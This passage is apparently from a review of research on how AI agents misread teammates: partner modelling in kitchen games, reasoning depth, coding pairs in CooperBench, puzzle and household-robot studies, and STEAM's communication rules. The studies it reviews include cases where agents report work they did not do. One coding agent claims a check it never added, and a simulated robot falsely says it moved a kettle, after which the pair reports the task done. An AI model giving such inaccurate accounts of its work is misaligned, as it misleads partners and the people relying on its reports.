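The top of the fraction is how often the agent used a policy with the type as a whole, and the bottom is how often it used that policy with this individual. Half of all patients had open surgery, including 24% of those with small stones and 77% of those with large stones. The successes and failures of open surgery therefore count about double for small stones (0.5 / 0.24) and about two thirds for large stones (0.5 / 0.77). With this weighting, the recovery rate is 83% for open surgery, the better treatment, and 78% for closed surgery. A learning program with the correction estimated 84% and 79%, while a standard one estimated 77% and 83% and so preferred the worse treatment.

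They also tested the method in a game in which two predators have to catch the same prey. The agent chose from four policies, one of which was best with every partner. They then skewed the mix of training partners to make each of the other policies look good in turn. Four existing methods chose whichever policy the skewed mix favored, as did a version of the new method without the weights. The full method kept choosing the best policy. Letting the agents watch a partner for 15 steps instead of 5 improved most of the older methods by about 10%, but left them about 40% behind the full method.

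The correction works only if the agent knows which individual each experience came from and nothing else distorts the comparison. In all the experiments, the agent worked with one partner at a time. In larger teams, the results of working with one partner may also depend on who else is on the team. Xing and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Knowing what a partner is doing, and acting on it

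A correct model of a teammate helps only if the agent acts on it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, using a burrito kitchen based on the game Overcooked. They use "skill" to mean the job a partner is currently doing, such as washing plates, not how well it does that job.

Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, uses a language model to choose its own jobs and a separate program to track its partner's. For each possible job, the program estimates how likely the partner's recent movements would be and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It interrupts the agent's current job only when several conditions hold:

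- the partner's recent movements have a probability below 0.04 under the job it seemed to be doing;
- that estimate had a probability of at least 0.65 and had stayed the same for three updates;
- the agent is in the middle of a job and hasn't interrupted one in the last six steps.

The language model then chooses a new job based on the updated probabilities. The conditions are meant to keep the agent from dropping its work every time the partner takes an odd step.

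Goel and colleagues trained 12 partners by reinforcement learning, with rewards that gave them different preferences. Four varied in how much they liked plating food and washing dishes, four in how much they liked chopping and using the rice pot, and four in how much they liked fetching mushrooms and rice. They mainly compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, a language-model agent that also predicts its partner's intentions but doesn't stop a job just because the partner has changed what it is doing. This table lists BayesBeliefAgent's result first and ProAgent's second.

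| Measure | Open kitchen | Ring kitchen | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about the partner's job | 79% / 78% | 71% / 71% | 61% / 60% |
| Did an unhelpful job despite a correct estimate | 20% / 41% | 28% / 38% | 42% / 47% |
| Switched to a helpful job within three steps of a surprise | 66% / 39% | 54% / 43% | 31% / 26% |
| Did the same job as the partner | 15% / 30% | 23% / 30% | 37% / 41% |

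ProAgent and BayesBeliefAgent were equally good at telling what their partner was doing. But in the open kitchen, even when ProAgent was right about this, it did something unhelpful in 41% of cases, about twice as often as BayesBeliefAgent. People decided which jobs counted as helpful, so the exact percentages depend on their judgement.

The next table shows average team rewards. In the version without interruptions, the language model gets the same probabilities but can change jobs only when its current one ends. GAMMA and TALENTS are reinforcement learning agents trained for this kitchen.

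| Kitchen and partners' preferences | ProAgent | Without interruptions | BayesBeliefAgent | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 732 | 1,190 | 1,533 | 1,189 | 1,212 |
| Open, chopping and rice pot | 388 | 263 | 337 | 360 | 398 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 549 | 1,110 | 1,420 | 692 | 1,101 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 313 | 566 | 663 | 1,124 | 1,019 |
| Ring, chopping and rice pot | 161 | 264 | 231 | 649 | 935 |
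| Ring, fetching ingredients | 271 | 439 | 506 | 864 | 1,237 |
| Forced Coordination, all three groups | 0–9 | 8–15 | 9–18 | 46–64 | 34–53 |

Interruptions raised the average reward in eight of the nine settings. They also helped when the language model never saw the probabilities. That version scored 1,405 with the plating and washing partners in the open kitchen, compared with 1,190 for the version that saw the probabilities but couldn't interrupt. But rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of more than 400 in some settings, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

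BayesBeliefAgent beat ProAgent and another language-model agent, Hypothetical Minds, in eight settings, but at least one of the trained agents beat it in seven. In Forced Coordination, where the partners depend on each other most, none of the language-model agents achieved much. These results came from GPT-4o, and a version with GPT-5.2 did about equally well. Both models are now well behind the best available.

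Replanning more often can work as well as tracking the partner's job, if the number of replans doesn't matter. In the open kitchen with plating and washing partners, an agent that replanned every ten steps scored 1,490 with 43 replans per game, while BayesBeliefAgent scored 1,533 with two. With the chopping and rice pot partners, the agent that replanned every ten steps did better, scoring 515 with 15 replans to BayesBeliefAgent's 337 with 1.8. The main advantage of tracking the partner's job is therefore that the agent can tell when it doesn't need to replan.

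Team rewards alone would not have shown that ProAgent's beliefs were accurate but its timing was poor. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) lists several studies that have agents model others but report no score for those models. Other language models have trouble with the earlier step of forming accurate beliefs about another player. In tests with simulated opponents, *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) finds it easier to show that language models use information about an opponent than that they infer it from play.

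### Reasoning at the wrong depth

A partner's next move may also depend on what it expects the agent to do. Reasoning about what another agent knows, believes and intends is called theory of mind, and it can have several layers. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) numbers these layers by depth. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes its partner is at depth 1.

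In one game, two agents repeatedly choose A or B and score only if their choices differ. Each agent sees what the other chose in the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A.

| Agent's depth | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose A again | Switches to B |
| 1 | Switch to B | Stays with A |
| 2 | Stay with A | Switches to B |

If both agents are at depth 0, both switch to B and miss again, then keep switching together and missing forever. If both are at depth 1, each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A and miss in every round. If one agent is at depth 0 and the other at depth 1, they succeed at once, because the depth-0 agent switches and the depth-1 agent stays.

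Mu and colleagues describe two agents as aligned when their depths differ by one. The table suggests a simpler rule for this game. Agents at even depths switch and agents at odd depths stay, so a pair succeeds if one depth is even and the other odd. A pair can therefore succeed without either agent reasoning deeply.

The experiments used language-model agents built on Llama 3.3 70B, with 30 runs for each pairing. Each matching game lasted 15 rounds and was worth up to 75 points. In two navigation tasks, the agents had to get past each other on a small grid, and in the Overcooked task they had to deliver a soup. For these three tasks, the table gives the average number of steps, counting a failed run as the maximum allowed (30 or 100 steps). Ranges cover different partners or roles.

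| Pair | Matching game, points | Wider grid, steps | Narrower grid, steps | Overcooked, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depths 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Depths 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| Depths 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| Depths 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2–30.0 | 29.9–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |
| Depths 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| Depths 1 and 2 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |
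| Adaptive agent with a fixed depth | 70–75 | 5.9–7.8 | 7.0–10.5 | 43.5–52.2 |
| Two adaptive agents | 0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Two adaptive agents that choose partly at random | 68.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

The adaptive agent estimates its partner's depth of reasoning. It keeps three models of its partner, at depths 0, 1 and 2, counts how often each has wrongly predicted the partner's move, and acts on the prediction of the model with the fewest errors. In the matching game, it averages 73 points across partners at the three depths, compared with 50 for an agent that always reasons at depth 1 and 25 for agents that always reason at depth 0 or always at depth 2.

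Two such agents fail completely when they play the matching game together, because each is trying to adapt to a partner that is changing in the same way. Each starts by assuming that the other is at depth 0 and will switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other is at depth 1 and will stay, so both switch. All three imaginary partners have now made one mistake, so they are tied. Assuming that the agents resolve ties in favour of the lowest depth, which also fits the other scores, they go back to depth 0 and repeat the cycle.

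The other version of the adaptive agent chooses among the imaginary partners at random. Each mistake cuts an imaginary partner's weight by almost two thirds, which makes the agent less likely to choose it. When this version plays with a copy of itself, the two agents eventually act on different predictions, and then they have no reason to change their choices. It scores slightly less than the first version with most fixed partners, but 68.2 with a copy of itself.

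Reasoning depth matters less when more than one reply would work. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the matching game, so each choice by the partner left two good replies. Most mismatched pairs then scored between 35 and 66 points, and one matched pairing averaged only 46.5. The experimenters also made the language model's choices more random, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

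The benefit was also smaller with a wider range of partners. In Overcooked, Mu and colleagues paired each kind of agent with the others, including a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agent took 48.1 steps on average, while the best fixed-depth agent took 56.0 and the trained agent took 49.1.

The three imaginary partners are themselves a short list of types. The adaptive agent gave depth 0 an average weight of 93% with the planning program as its partner and 80% with the trained agent, though neither program was built to reason at any of the three depths. As with the alternating robot, the high weight means only that depth 0 predicted the partner's moves better than the other two depths did.

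## Misread partners in teams of language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far had to infer what a partner was doing from its behaviour. Language-model agents can tell each other in plain English, so they also don't need arbitrary signals like the light in Cat and Dog. This helps less than it should, because an agent can receive a clear account of its partner's plan and still act as if the partner were not following it.

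### Two coding agents and one program

*CooperBench*, released in January 2026, tests this with 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add one new feature each. An agent sees only the description of its own feature and edits its own copy of the code, so it can't look at its partner's work. It can send messages at any time, and the partner receives them before taking its next step. When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of these tests.

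The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and compatible. For each group of features, the researchers wrote a single solution that contains all of them and passes all the tests. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged, so the agents usually have to coordinate. A small language model resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so they don't count as failures.

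For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent. The table shows how many of the 652 tasks each model solved. All five models date from 2025.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
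| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Across the five models, pairs with messages solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents did. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Splitting the work is unlikely to be the main cause of this loss, though it could account for some of it. Splitting would make the task harder for anyone, yet in the revised version of *CooperBench*, presented in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Weak programming doesn't fully explain the agents' result either, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

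On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought one extra feature, and features failed independently at the rate the pairs' results imply, success would have fallen only to about 57% and 47%. The agents in larger teams therefore seem to have interfered with each other. But the tasks came from only three sets, and pairs did far better on these than on the benchmark as a whole.

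### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed the tests on 20% of tasks when they could talk and 14% when they couldn't. The later merging steps try keeping both agents' changes and then use the small model. These steps recovered more of the work from pairs that couldn't talk, so both kinds of pair ended at 28%.

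Some habits were associated with fewer conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent stated a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Pairs that avoided conflicts sent about two plans for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.3. The pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often, 32.6 times per run compared with 22.5. These figures don't show that the habits prevented conflicts, since a pair may ask more questions because it is already having problems.

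Agents can also avoid conflicting edits without solving the task. In one run, two agents had to extend a function that groups items in Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. One was adding an option to distinguish capital from small letters, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly stated that the capital-letter option should be off by default. The second later said it was on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

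Successful pairs sometimes settled such matters explicitly. Both agents confirmed who would do what, or one proposed two complete plans and the other picked one. The researchers saw this rarely, though they had not prompted it. (The next section covers ways to build such agreements and checks into a team.)

### Hearing a plan and ignoring it

To find out why pairs failed, the *CooperBench* researchers read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

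- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly said what it was doing, but the other acted as if that work weren't happening.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise its partner had no way to check.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange the information they needed. In one run, an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer.

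In the paper's example of an expectation failure, agent A announced that it would edit a file called prompts.py and call a function its partner was supplying. Agent B replied with the exact place where it would insert its own code. Both agents then had the information they needed to make their parts fit together, but A wrote its part as if B's code would not exist, and the merge failed. In the chain from observation to outcome, A received the observation but left it out of its prediction of the merged file's contents.

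Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that their versions would clash if the partner also added the first agent's code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. It made a mistake in that part, the faulty version survived the merge, and the tests failed. Stanford HAI describes this as disregarding the warning. The reply could also have been a clumsy attempt to prevent a clash by putting everything in one place, so labeling such exchanges takes a lot of interpretation.

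The researchers suggest that training may partly cause expectation failures. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since a user may be trying to mislead them. An agent in a separate workspace can't verify anything its partner says about the code, so it may discount true reports along with false ones.

They didn't test this conjecture, and some of their cases fit it badly. In one, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had. The check was missing from the merged code, but the partner trusted the report too readily and built on it. Distrust may still explain other failures. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's behaviour before and after the training that makes it cautious. They could also give some pairs a way to inspect each other's code, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether those pairs stop ignoring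 each other's plans.

The percentages are also uncertain. If the 50 runs are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 29 to 56% for expectation failures and 21 to 46% for broken commitments. These intervals overlap, so expectation failures may not be the most common kind.

GPT-5 sorted all the failed runs by visible symptom, such as duplicated work or unanswered questions, and the paper reports that human experts agreed with it on 48 of 50. This supports the symptom labels, but not the judgements about causes. GPT-5 had to find evidence in the conversation before calling something a coordination failure. This rule keeps bad code from being counted as one, but it may miss assumptions that neither agent mentioned.

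### Later results

A report on the benchmark's website from May 2026, CooperBench (2026), gives much higher scores for pairs.

| Set-up | Tasks passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 362 of 652 | 56% |
| Two agents with a shared code repository | 329 of 645 | 51% |
| Team with a leader, a shared task list and shared notes | 390 of 636 | 61% |

The gap between one agent and an ordinary pair has shrunk to under five points, which could be chance if the runs are independent. Better models may have narrowed the gap, but these pairs also shared a repository, so it is unclear from the report how much each contributed. The single-agent baseline also varies. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (June 2026) gives 48% for a single agent and 62% for a team, both using OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

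A shared repository lets agents check some of each other's claims, so the smaller gap is compatible with the conjecture about distrust. But a repository also helps agents combine their edits, so the smaller gap doesn't confirm the conjecture. Agents with access to a repository also may not use it. The revised *CooperBench* lists trouble with version control tools, which track and combine changes to code, among its three main kinds of failure.

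Evidence from the newest models comes from other tasks. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could coordinate by leaving information in a shared store, though nobody told them to. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.4 each did so in 50 of 50 simulated worlds, while one of Google's Pro models never did. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store, and less in whether they used what they found there. Coordination also depended on whether an agent checked the store again after its partner had written to it. Results for weaker models could be unstable. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 26 of 49 worlds in the original experiment but only 7 of 28 in a direct replication.

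Neither this study nor the kitchen and card-game tests by Chirra and colleagues shows whether the newest models take account of a partner's stated plan when both are editing the same code.

### Misreading the puzzle or failing to adapt

An agent can fail a task by misreading what is in front of it as well as by misreading its partner. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) try to separate these errors using four puzzles in which the two players have different information or abilities. They ran each puzzle 100 times with two copies of GPT-4o, which was already an old model.

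Pairs succeeded 34% of the time in the hardest puzzle, where one agent had to describe four abstract shapes to a partner that couldn't see the target. They succeeded 55% of the time when one agent guided the other across a map, 73% when one could place only Xs on a grid and the other only Os, and 80% when they compared two versions of a scene. Another copy of GPT-4o then read all 400 conversations and listed 1,621 errors, which a clustering program sorted into six groups. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

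| Category | Error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misreading the picture | 91 | 5.6% |
| Perception | Reasoning wrongly about space | 97 | 6.0% |
| Adaptation | Losing track of what has been tried | 245 | 15.1% |
| Adaptation | Not using feedback | 344 | 21.2% |
| Coordination | Not checking the team's progress | 562 | 34.7% |
| Coordination | Vague or redundant messages | 282 | 17.4% |

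Perception accounts for 11.6% of the errors, adaptation for 36.3% and coordination for 52.1%. In one adaptation error, an agent submitted a sequence of shapes and learned that two were wrong. It tried another sequence, then resubmitted the first. In one coordination error, a tool reported that a grid still differed from the target in one place, but both agents declared the grid finished and blamed the tool.

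The most common errors weren't the ones most closely tied to failure. Agents failed to use feedback in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. They failed to check progress in 70% of unsuccessful conversations but 89% of successful ones, perhaps because pairs that checked more had more chances to do it badly.

Even the result for feedback is hard to interpret. Every failed conversation ran to the limit of 30 turns, while successful ones averaged 11, so failing pairs had more turns in which to make errors. An agent also can't resubmit a rejected answer until it has had one rejected. Ignoring feedback probably does prevent recovery, but the comparison exaggerates how well it predicts failure.

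The labels may undercount perception errors, because GPT-4o was judging conversations between copies of itself, and a model that misreads a picture may not notice when its copy does the same. Hernandez and Wilson also chose the number of categories. They had the program make three groups and split each in two, so it would have produced six whatever the errors looked like.

They tested the categories by adding instructions to both agents' prompts that targeted the six kinds of error. For example, the agents were told never to resubmit a failed answer and to confirm shared understanding before going on. Success rose from 60.5% to 70.5% across 200 new conversations. It rose in all four puzzles, though the gain in any single puzzle could be due to chance. The experiment had no comparison prompt of similar length, so it can't show whether the categories mattered or whether general advice to be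 careful would have worked as well.

### A kettle that nobody had moved

Agents can fail by ignoring a partner's true statement or by believing a false one. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) gave household chores to two simulated agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The agents started in different rooms, and each had a private map of the rooms and objects it had seen. The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the standard instructions. A conflict means both agents chose the same action on the same object at the same time.

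| Set-up | Tasks completed | Decisions in conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Each message uses up a step | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |

Silent agents constantly duplicated each other's work but usually finished the job. Agents that could talk divided the work better but finished less often. The time spent on messages can't be the whole reason, because success didn't improve when messages took no time. Success also fell by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. All three models, including Sonnet, are several generations old. The sample may also be smaller than the stated 80 tasks, because Sonnet's success rates are impossible with 80 tasks but would all fit 51.

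Dongre and Hakkani-Tür trace the problem to what the agents said. Depending on the set-up, 60 to 69% of the objects and places they mentioned were things neither agent had seen. When sending a message used up a step, only 12% of mentions were of something the sender had seen and the partner hadn't.

To measure the effect on beliefs, they compare what the two agents have seen or heard about. The overlap between their belief sets *B*₀ and *B*₁ is

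|*B*₀ ∩ *B*₁| / |*B*₀ ∪ *B*₁|,

the number of things both know of divided by the number that at least one knows of. Suppose each agent has seen eight things, six of them the same. The overlap is 6/10. If one agent tells the other about something only it has seen, the overlap rises to 7/10. If it instead mentions two things that neither has seen, the overlap falls to 6/12. In the experiment where messages cost a step, they lowered the overlap by 0.15. When the researchers left out mentions of unseen things, messages raised it by 0.19.

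These figures are not a count of falsehoods. An agent that says it will look for the lamp named in its instructions mentions an unseen object without claiming anything false. In one task that the agents completed only when they could talk, two of the four things named in a helpful message fell into this category. Also, when an agent mentions an unseen object, the measure adds it to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's. This usually lowers the overlap, even if both agents have read about the object in the same instructions.

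One episode shows more clearly how a false belief can spread. The agents had to carry a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then move everything to a chair in the dining room.

1. The robot reported at once that it had moved the kettle, which was false. The humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle.
2. The humanoid then confirmed that the kettle had been moved, while the robot reported that it couldn't find it.
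3. The humanoid corrected the robot, telling it that this part of the task was complete. The robot soon agreed.
4. When they couldn't find the lamp either, they agreed to skip it, and later skipped the backpack too. They finished by reporting that the kettle was being placed on the chair.

Silent agents had completed 83% of this task. These two completed none of it.

Each agent had good evidence against the claim, because it had looked for the kettle without finding it. Suppose the robot's own search left it with a probability of 0.1 that the kettle was in the entryway. The humanoid's confirmation should not have changed that probability, because the humanoid was repeating the robot's own report and would have done so whether or not the report was true. If the humanoid had instead checked for itself, and would confirm the move 90% of the time when it had happened and 10% of the time when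 it hadn't, its confirmation would have raised the probability to 0.5.

### Forgetting what a partner doesn't know

The household agents were wrong about the facts, but an agent can also be wrong about what its partner knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues test this in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) with a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. They have to find a Schelling point, an option that each expects the other to see as the obvious choice. In one scenario, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

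| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It belongs to neither job |

The prompts also told each player what the other knew. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's job, most other models coordinated on the expected word in 20 to 30% of games. When neither knew, most did so in 10 to 30% of games even when a prompt told them to think about their partner's knowledge, and in almost no games without that prompt.

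When only the tailor knew both jobs, most failures came from the tailor choosing "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon also knew who its partner was. In their written reasoning, models in this condition often misstated or ignored what their partner knew, but seldom misstated what they knew themselves. When neither player knew the other's job, the most common error was picking the word for one's own job as though it would stand out to everyone. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate, much as ProAgent could identify its partner's job in the kitchen and then do something unhelpful.

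These errors may not have caused the failures. Rocca and colleagues looked for them only in games where the players chose different words, so we don't know how often they occurred in successful games. Weaker models' reasoning about their partner often contradicted the prompt even when they succeeded.

The labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers had not yet measured how well they agreed with labels from people or other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it as a player, because it had chosen which words went with which jobs. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's job. A surgeon who doesn't know the other player is a tailor has no connection to "fabric" or "bicycle", and has to guess which word will seem more neutral to a stranger.

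Language models can do well at similar games when both players have the same information. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people raised their performance to the human level or above.

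The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, but together they suggest that models have more trouble allowing for what a partner doesn't know than finding an obvious choice. Longer reasoning didn't help in Aharon and colleagues' tests. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

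## Agreements, messages and checks that prevent or repair misreadings

The tailor and the surgeon had to guess each other's word because they couldn't talk and had agreed on nothing beforehand. If they had agreed on a rule such as "pick the word that comes first in the alphabet", both would have chosen "bicycle" without thinking about each other's jobs. A team can avoid many misreadings like this by changing what its members have agreed, when they send messages and what they can check, even if no member gets better at inference.

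### Norms and looser agreements

Lybäck recommends norms and coalition agreements against the three errors that disrupt teamwork. Norms are lasting rules. Some come from outside the team, such as soccer's rule that only the goalkeeper may handle the ball, and others develop within the team. Coalition agreements are looser, and members can renegotiate them much faster. An agreement might cover strategy and roles for a long period, or just a single joint action, ending when that action does.

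Lybäck gives the example of two robots that want to move the same items to different places. Whenever one puts an item down, the other carries it back, so neither makes progress. A norm against moving anything a teammate has just delivered would stop this without either robot having to work out what the other was trying to do.

Norms can also help a team notice that a member is malfunctioning, but a norm based only on statistics may pick out the wrong member because, as Lybäck argues, it treats typical behaviour as the best behaviour. Suppose most goalkeepers stand within two metres of the goal line, and the team flags any that stand further out. A goalkeeper that stands five metres out and saves more shots than the others would be flagged, and the team might remove it.

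Lybäck prefers a "maladaption criterion", under which behaviour is abnormal only if it harms the performance of the individual or the team. The unusual goalkeeper is not abnormal by this criterion. But data on results takes longer to collect than data on positions. A team would need to see well over 100 shots to tell reliably whether a goalkeeper saves 60% of them or the usual 70%.

Lybäck also warns that norms are useful only while they match reality, and that some agreements should stay loose because too much conformity can make a team play worse. Lybäck did not test these recommendations in the thesis.

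### What a soccer team can settle before the game

Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, built agreements of this kind into a simulated soccer team and tested them. During a game, all 22 players shared one unreliable channel. If everyone else talked as fast as possible, a player would hear only one message in 42. But a team could communicate freely before the game, so that was when its players settled a "locker-room agreement". It covered:

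- formations, which give each player a role with a home position and a range to move in;
- triggers, which determine when the team changes formation;
- set-plays, which are plans for situations that come up often, such as corner kicks;
- the format of messages and the order in which players reply.

For example, a team that was two goals behind with one minute left switched to an attacking formation. Every player could keep track of the score and the time, so they all switched at once without a message. At a corner kick, each player worked out which assignment of players to positions required the least movement. Players that started from the same formation got the same answer, so they didn't need to watch one another to know who was going where.

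Stone and Veloso tested teams with and without parts of the agreement. Each version played 38 games against a default team that had rigid positions and no set-plays.

| Version | Won | Lost | Goals for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-plays only | 28 | 5 | 187–108 |
| Flexible positions only | 26 | 6 | 157–87 |
| Both | 34 | 1 | 223–82 |

Set-plays clearly helped, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from fewer misreadings, because a rehearsed corner kick may also be a better play than an improvised one.

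The agreement about replies has more direct evidence. A player that asked ten teammates where they were heard one answer when they all replied at once, and an average of 8.1 when they took turns in an agreed order.

An agreement like this can itself cause errors, because a player that misses a trigger keeps playing the old formation and expects its teammates to do the same. Stone and Veloso's players therefore stated in every message which formation they were using and when they had adopted it. If a player that had used formation 1 since the start of the game heard from a teammate that had used formation 3 since time step 50, it switched to formation 3. If its own information was newer, it told the teammate. The players also kept acting while they waited for messages, so a lost message did not stop the game.

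Time stamps can spread news of a change that one player has noticed, but they don't help when the team has no plan for the situation.

### STEAM and the duty to tell

Tambe's helicopter teams also relied on coordination planned in advance, which kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen. In one exercise, a pilot processed its orders before the others and flew to the battle position alone. In another, the commander stopped fighting and went home, leaving its company behind. At first the developers added a special plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing as the missions grew.

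Tambe replaced these plans with STEAM, a set of almost 300 general rules based on the joint commitments that Levesque and colleagues had described. It governs a team plan from start to finish:

1. The leader asks the team to commit to the plan, and each member confirms in turn. Nobody starts until everyone has confirmed. If the leader doesn't hear back in time, it asks again.
2. Members keep track of the roles the plan needs. If the only scout crashes, the others conclude that the plan has failed. They look for a replacement and go home if there isn't one.
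3. A member that learns that the goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters must tell the others before it drops the plan. It adds whatever they need for the next plan. A pilot that spots tanks on the route, for instance, also reports where they are.

Announcing every start and finish would take a great many messages, so STEAM weighs the cost of each one. Let τ be the probability that some teammates don't yet know that the plan has ended, *C*ₘ the cost if the team then acts out of step, and *C*꜀ the cost of a message. Silence costs τ*C*ₘ on average, so an agent sends the message only if

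τ*C*ₘ > *C*꜀.

Suppose a message costs 1 and acting out of step at a way-point costs 40. In good visibility, there might be a 2% chance that a teammate has missed the way-point. Silence then costs 0.8 on average, and the pilot says nothing. In poor visibility, the chance might be 30%, which raises the cost of silence to 12, so the pilot reports the way-point. (VERIFYAC, the test for robots with inconsistent beliefs, doesn't weigh costs in this way.)

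A pilot may also be unsure whether the plan has really failed. If δ is the probability that it has and *C*ₙ the cost of a false alarm, the rule becomes

δτ*C*ₘ > *C*꜀ + (1 − δ)*C*ₙ.

Suppose τ is 0.3 and the penalty for a false alarm is 8. If a tank has a 50% chance of making the route impassable, the two sides are 6 and 5, so the pilot tells the team to abandon the route. If the chance is 40%, the two sides are 4.8 and 5.8, so the pilot doesn't send that message. STEAM also has a milder message for such cases, which reports a possible threat without ending the plan.

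The rule depends on a good estimate of τ. STEAM has only rough values (low, medium and high) and assumes that pilots flying together see the same things. If a faulty sensor raises the real chance of a missed way-point from 2% to 10%, the expected loss from silence rises to 4, but the pilot still estimates it at 0.8 and sends nothing. A missed way-point like the one in Kaminka and Tambe's simulation can therefore go unreported even though everyone follows the rule.

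### How well the rule works

Tambe compared three helicopter teams under six sets of conditions. One followed the rule, one always communicated, and one communicated only when acting out of step would do serious harm. The first two completed their mission every time, but the team that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. When it had more than six pilots, its simulation could no longer run in real time. The third team sent almost no messages and got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody shared information that was only moderately important but that the others probably didn't know.

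In a second type of mission, where escorts protected transport helicopters, the near-silent team managed with one or two messages. But it went wrong when the transports arrived late at the meeting point, while the team using the rule adapted.

STEAM avoided almost all the breakdowns in the earlier exercises, and the transport mission needed no new coordination rules. The simulated soccer players used only 38% of STEAM's rules, partly because they often didn't notice a teammate's failure, such as a bad pass, and so couldn't carry out their duty to report it.

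Pynadath and Tambe compared the rule with better policies in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011). In their simulation, an escort helicopter destroys an enemy radar somewhere along a route. A transport flies low and at half speed until it knows that the radar is gone. The escort can tell the transport, for a penalty between 0 and 1, or leave it to notice on its own. They tested 121 combinations of this penalty and the transport's chance of noticing. The table shows how much reward the team lost compared with a team whose escort calculated the exact benefit of sending the message at that moment.

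| Escort's policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never tells | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always tells | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low cost of acting out of step | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of acting out of step | 0.083 | 0.587 |

With the low setting, STEAM loses less than half as much as either fixed policy, and with the medium setting, about half as much. It still loses something because it makes the same choice wherever the radar is. The message saves the transport about nine time steps if it has nine units left to fly, but only about six if it has six left. If sending the message carries a high penalty, it may be worth sending with nine units left but not with six.

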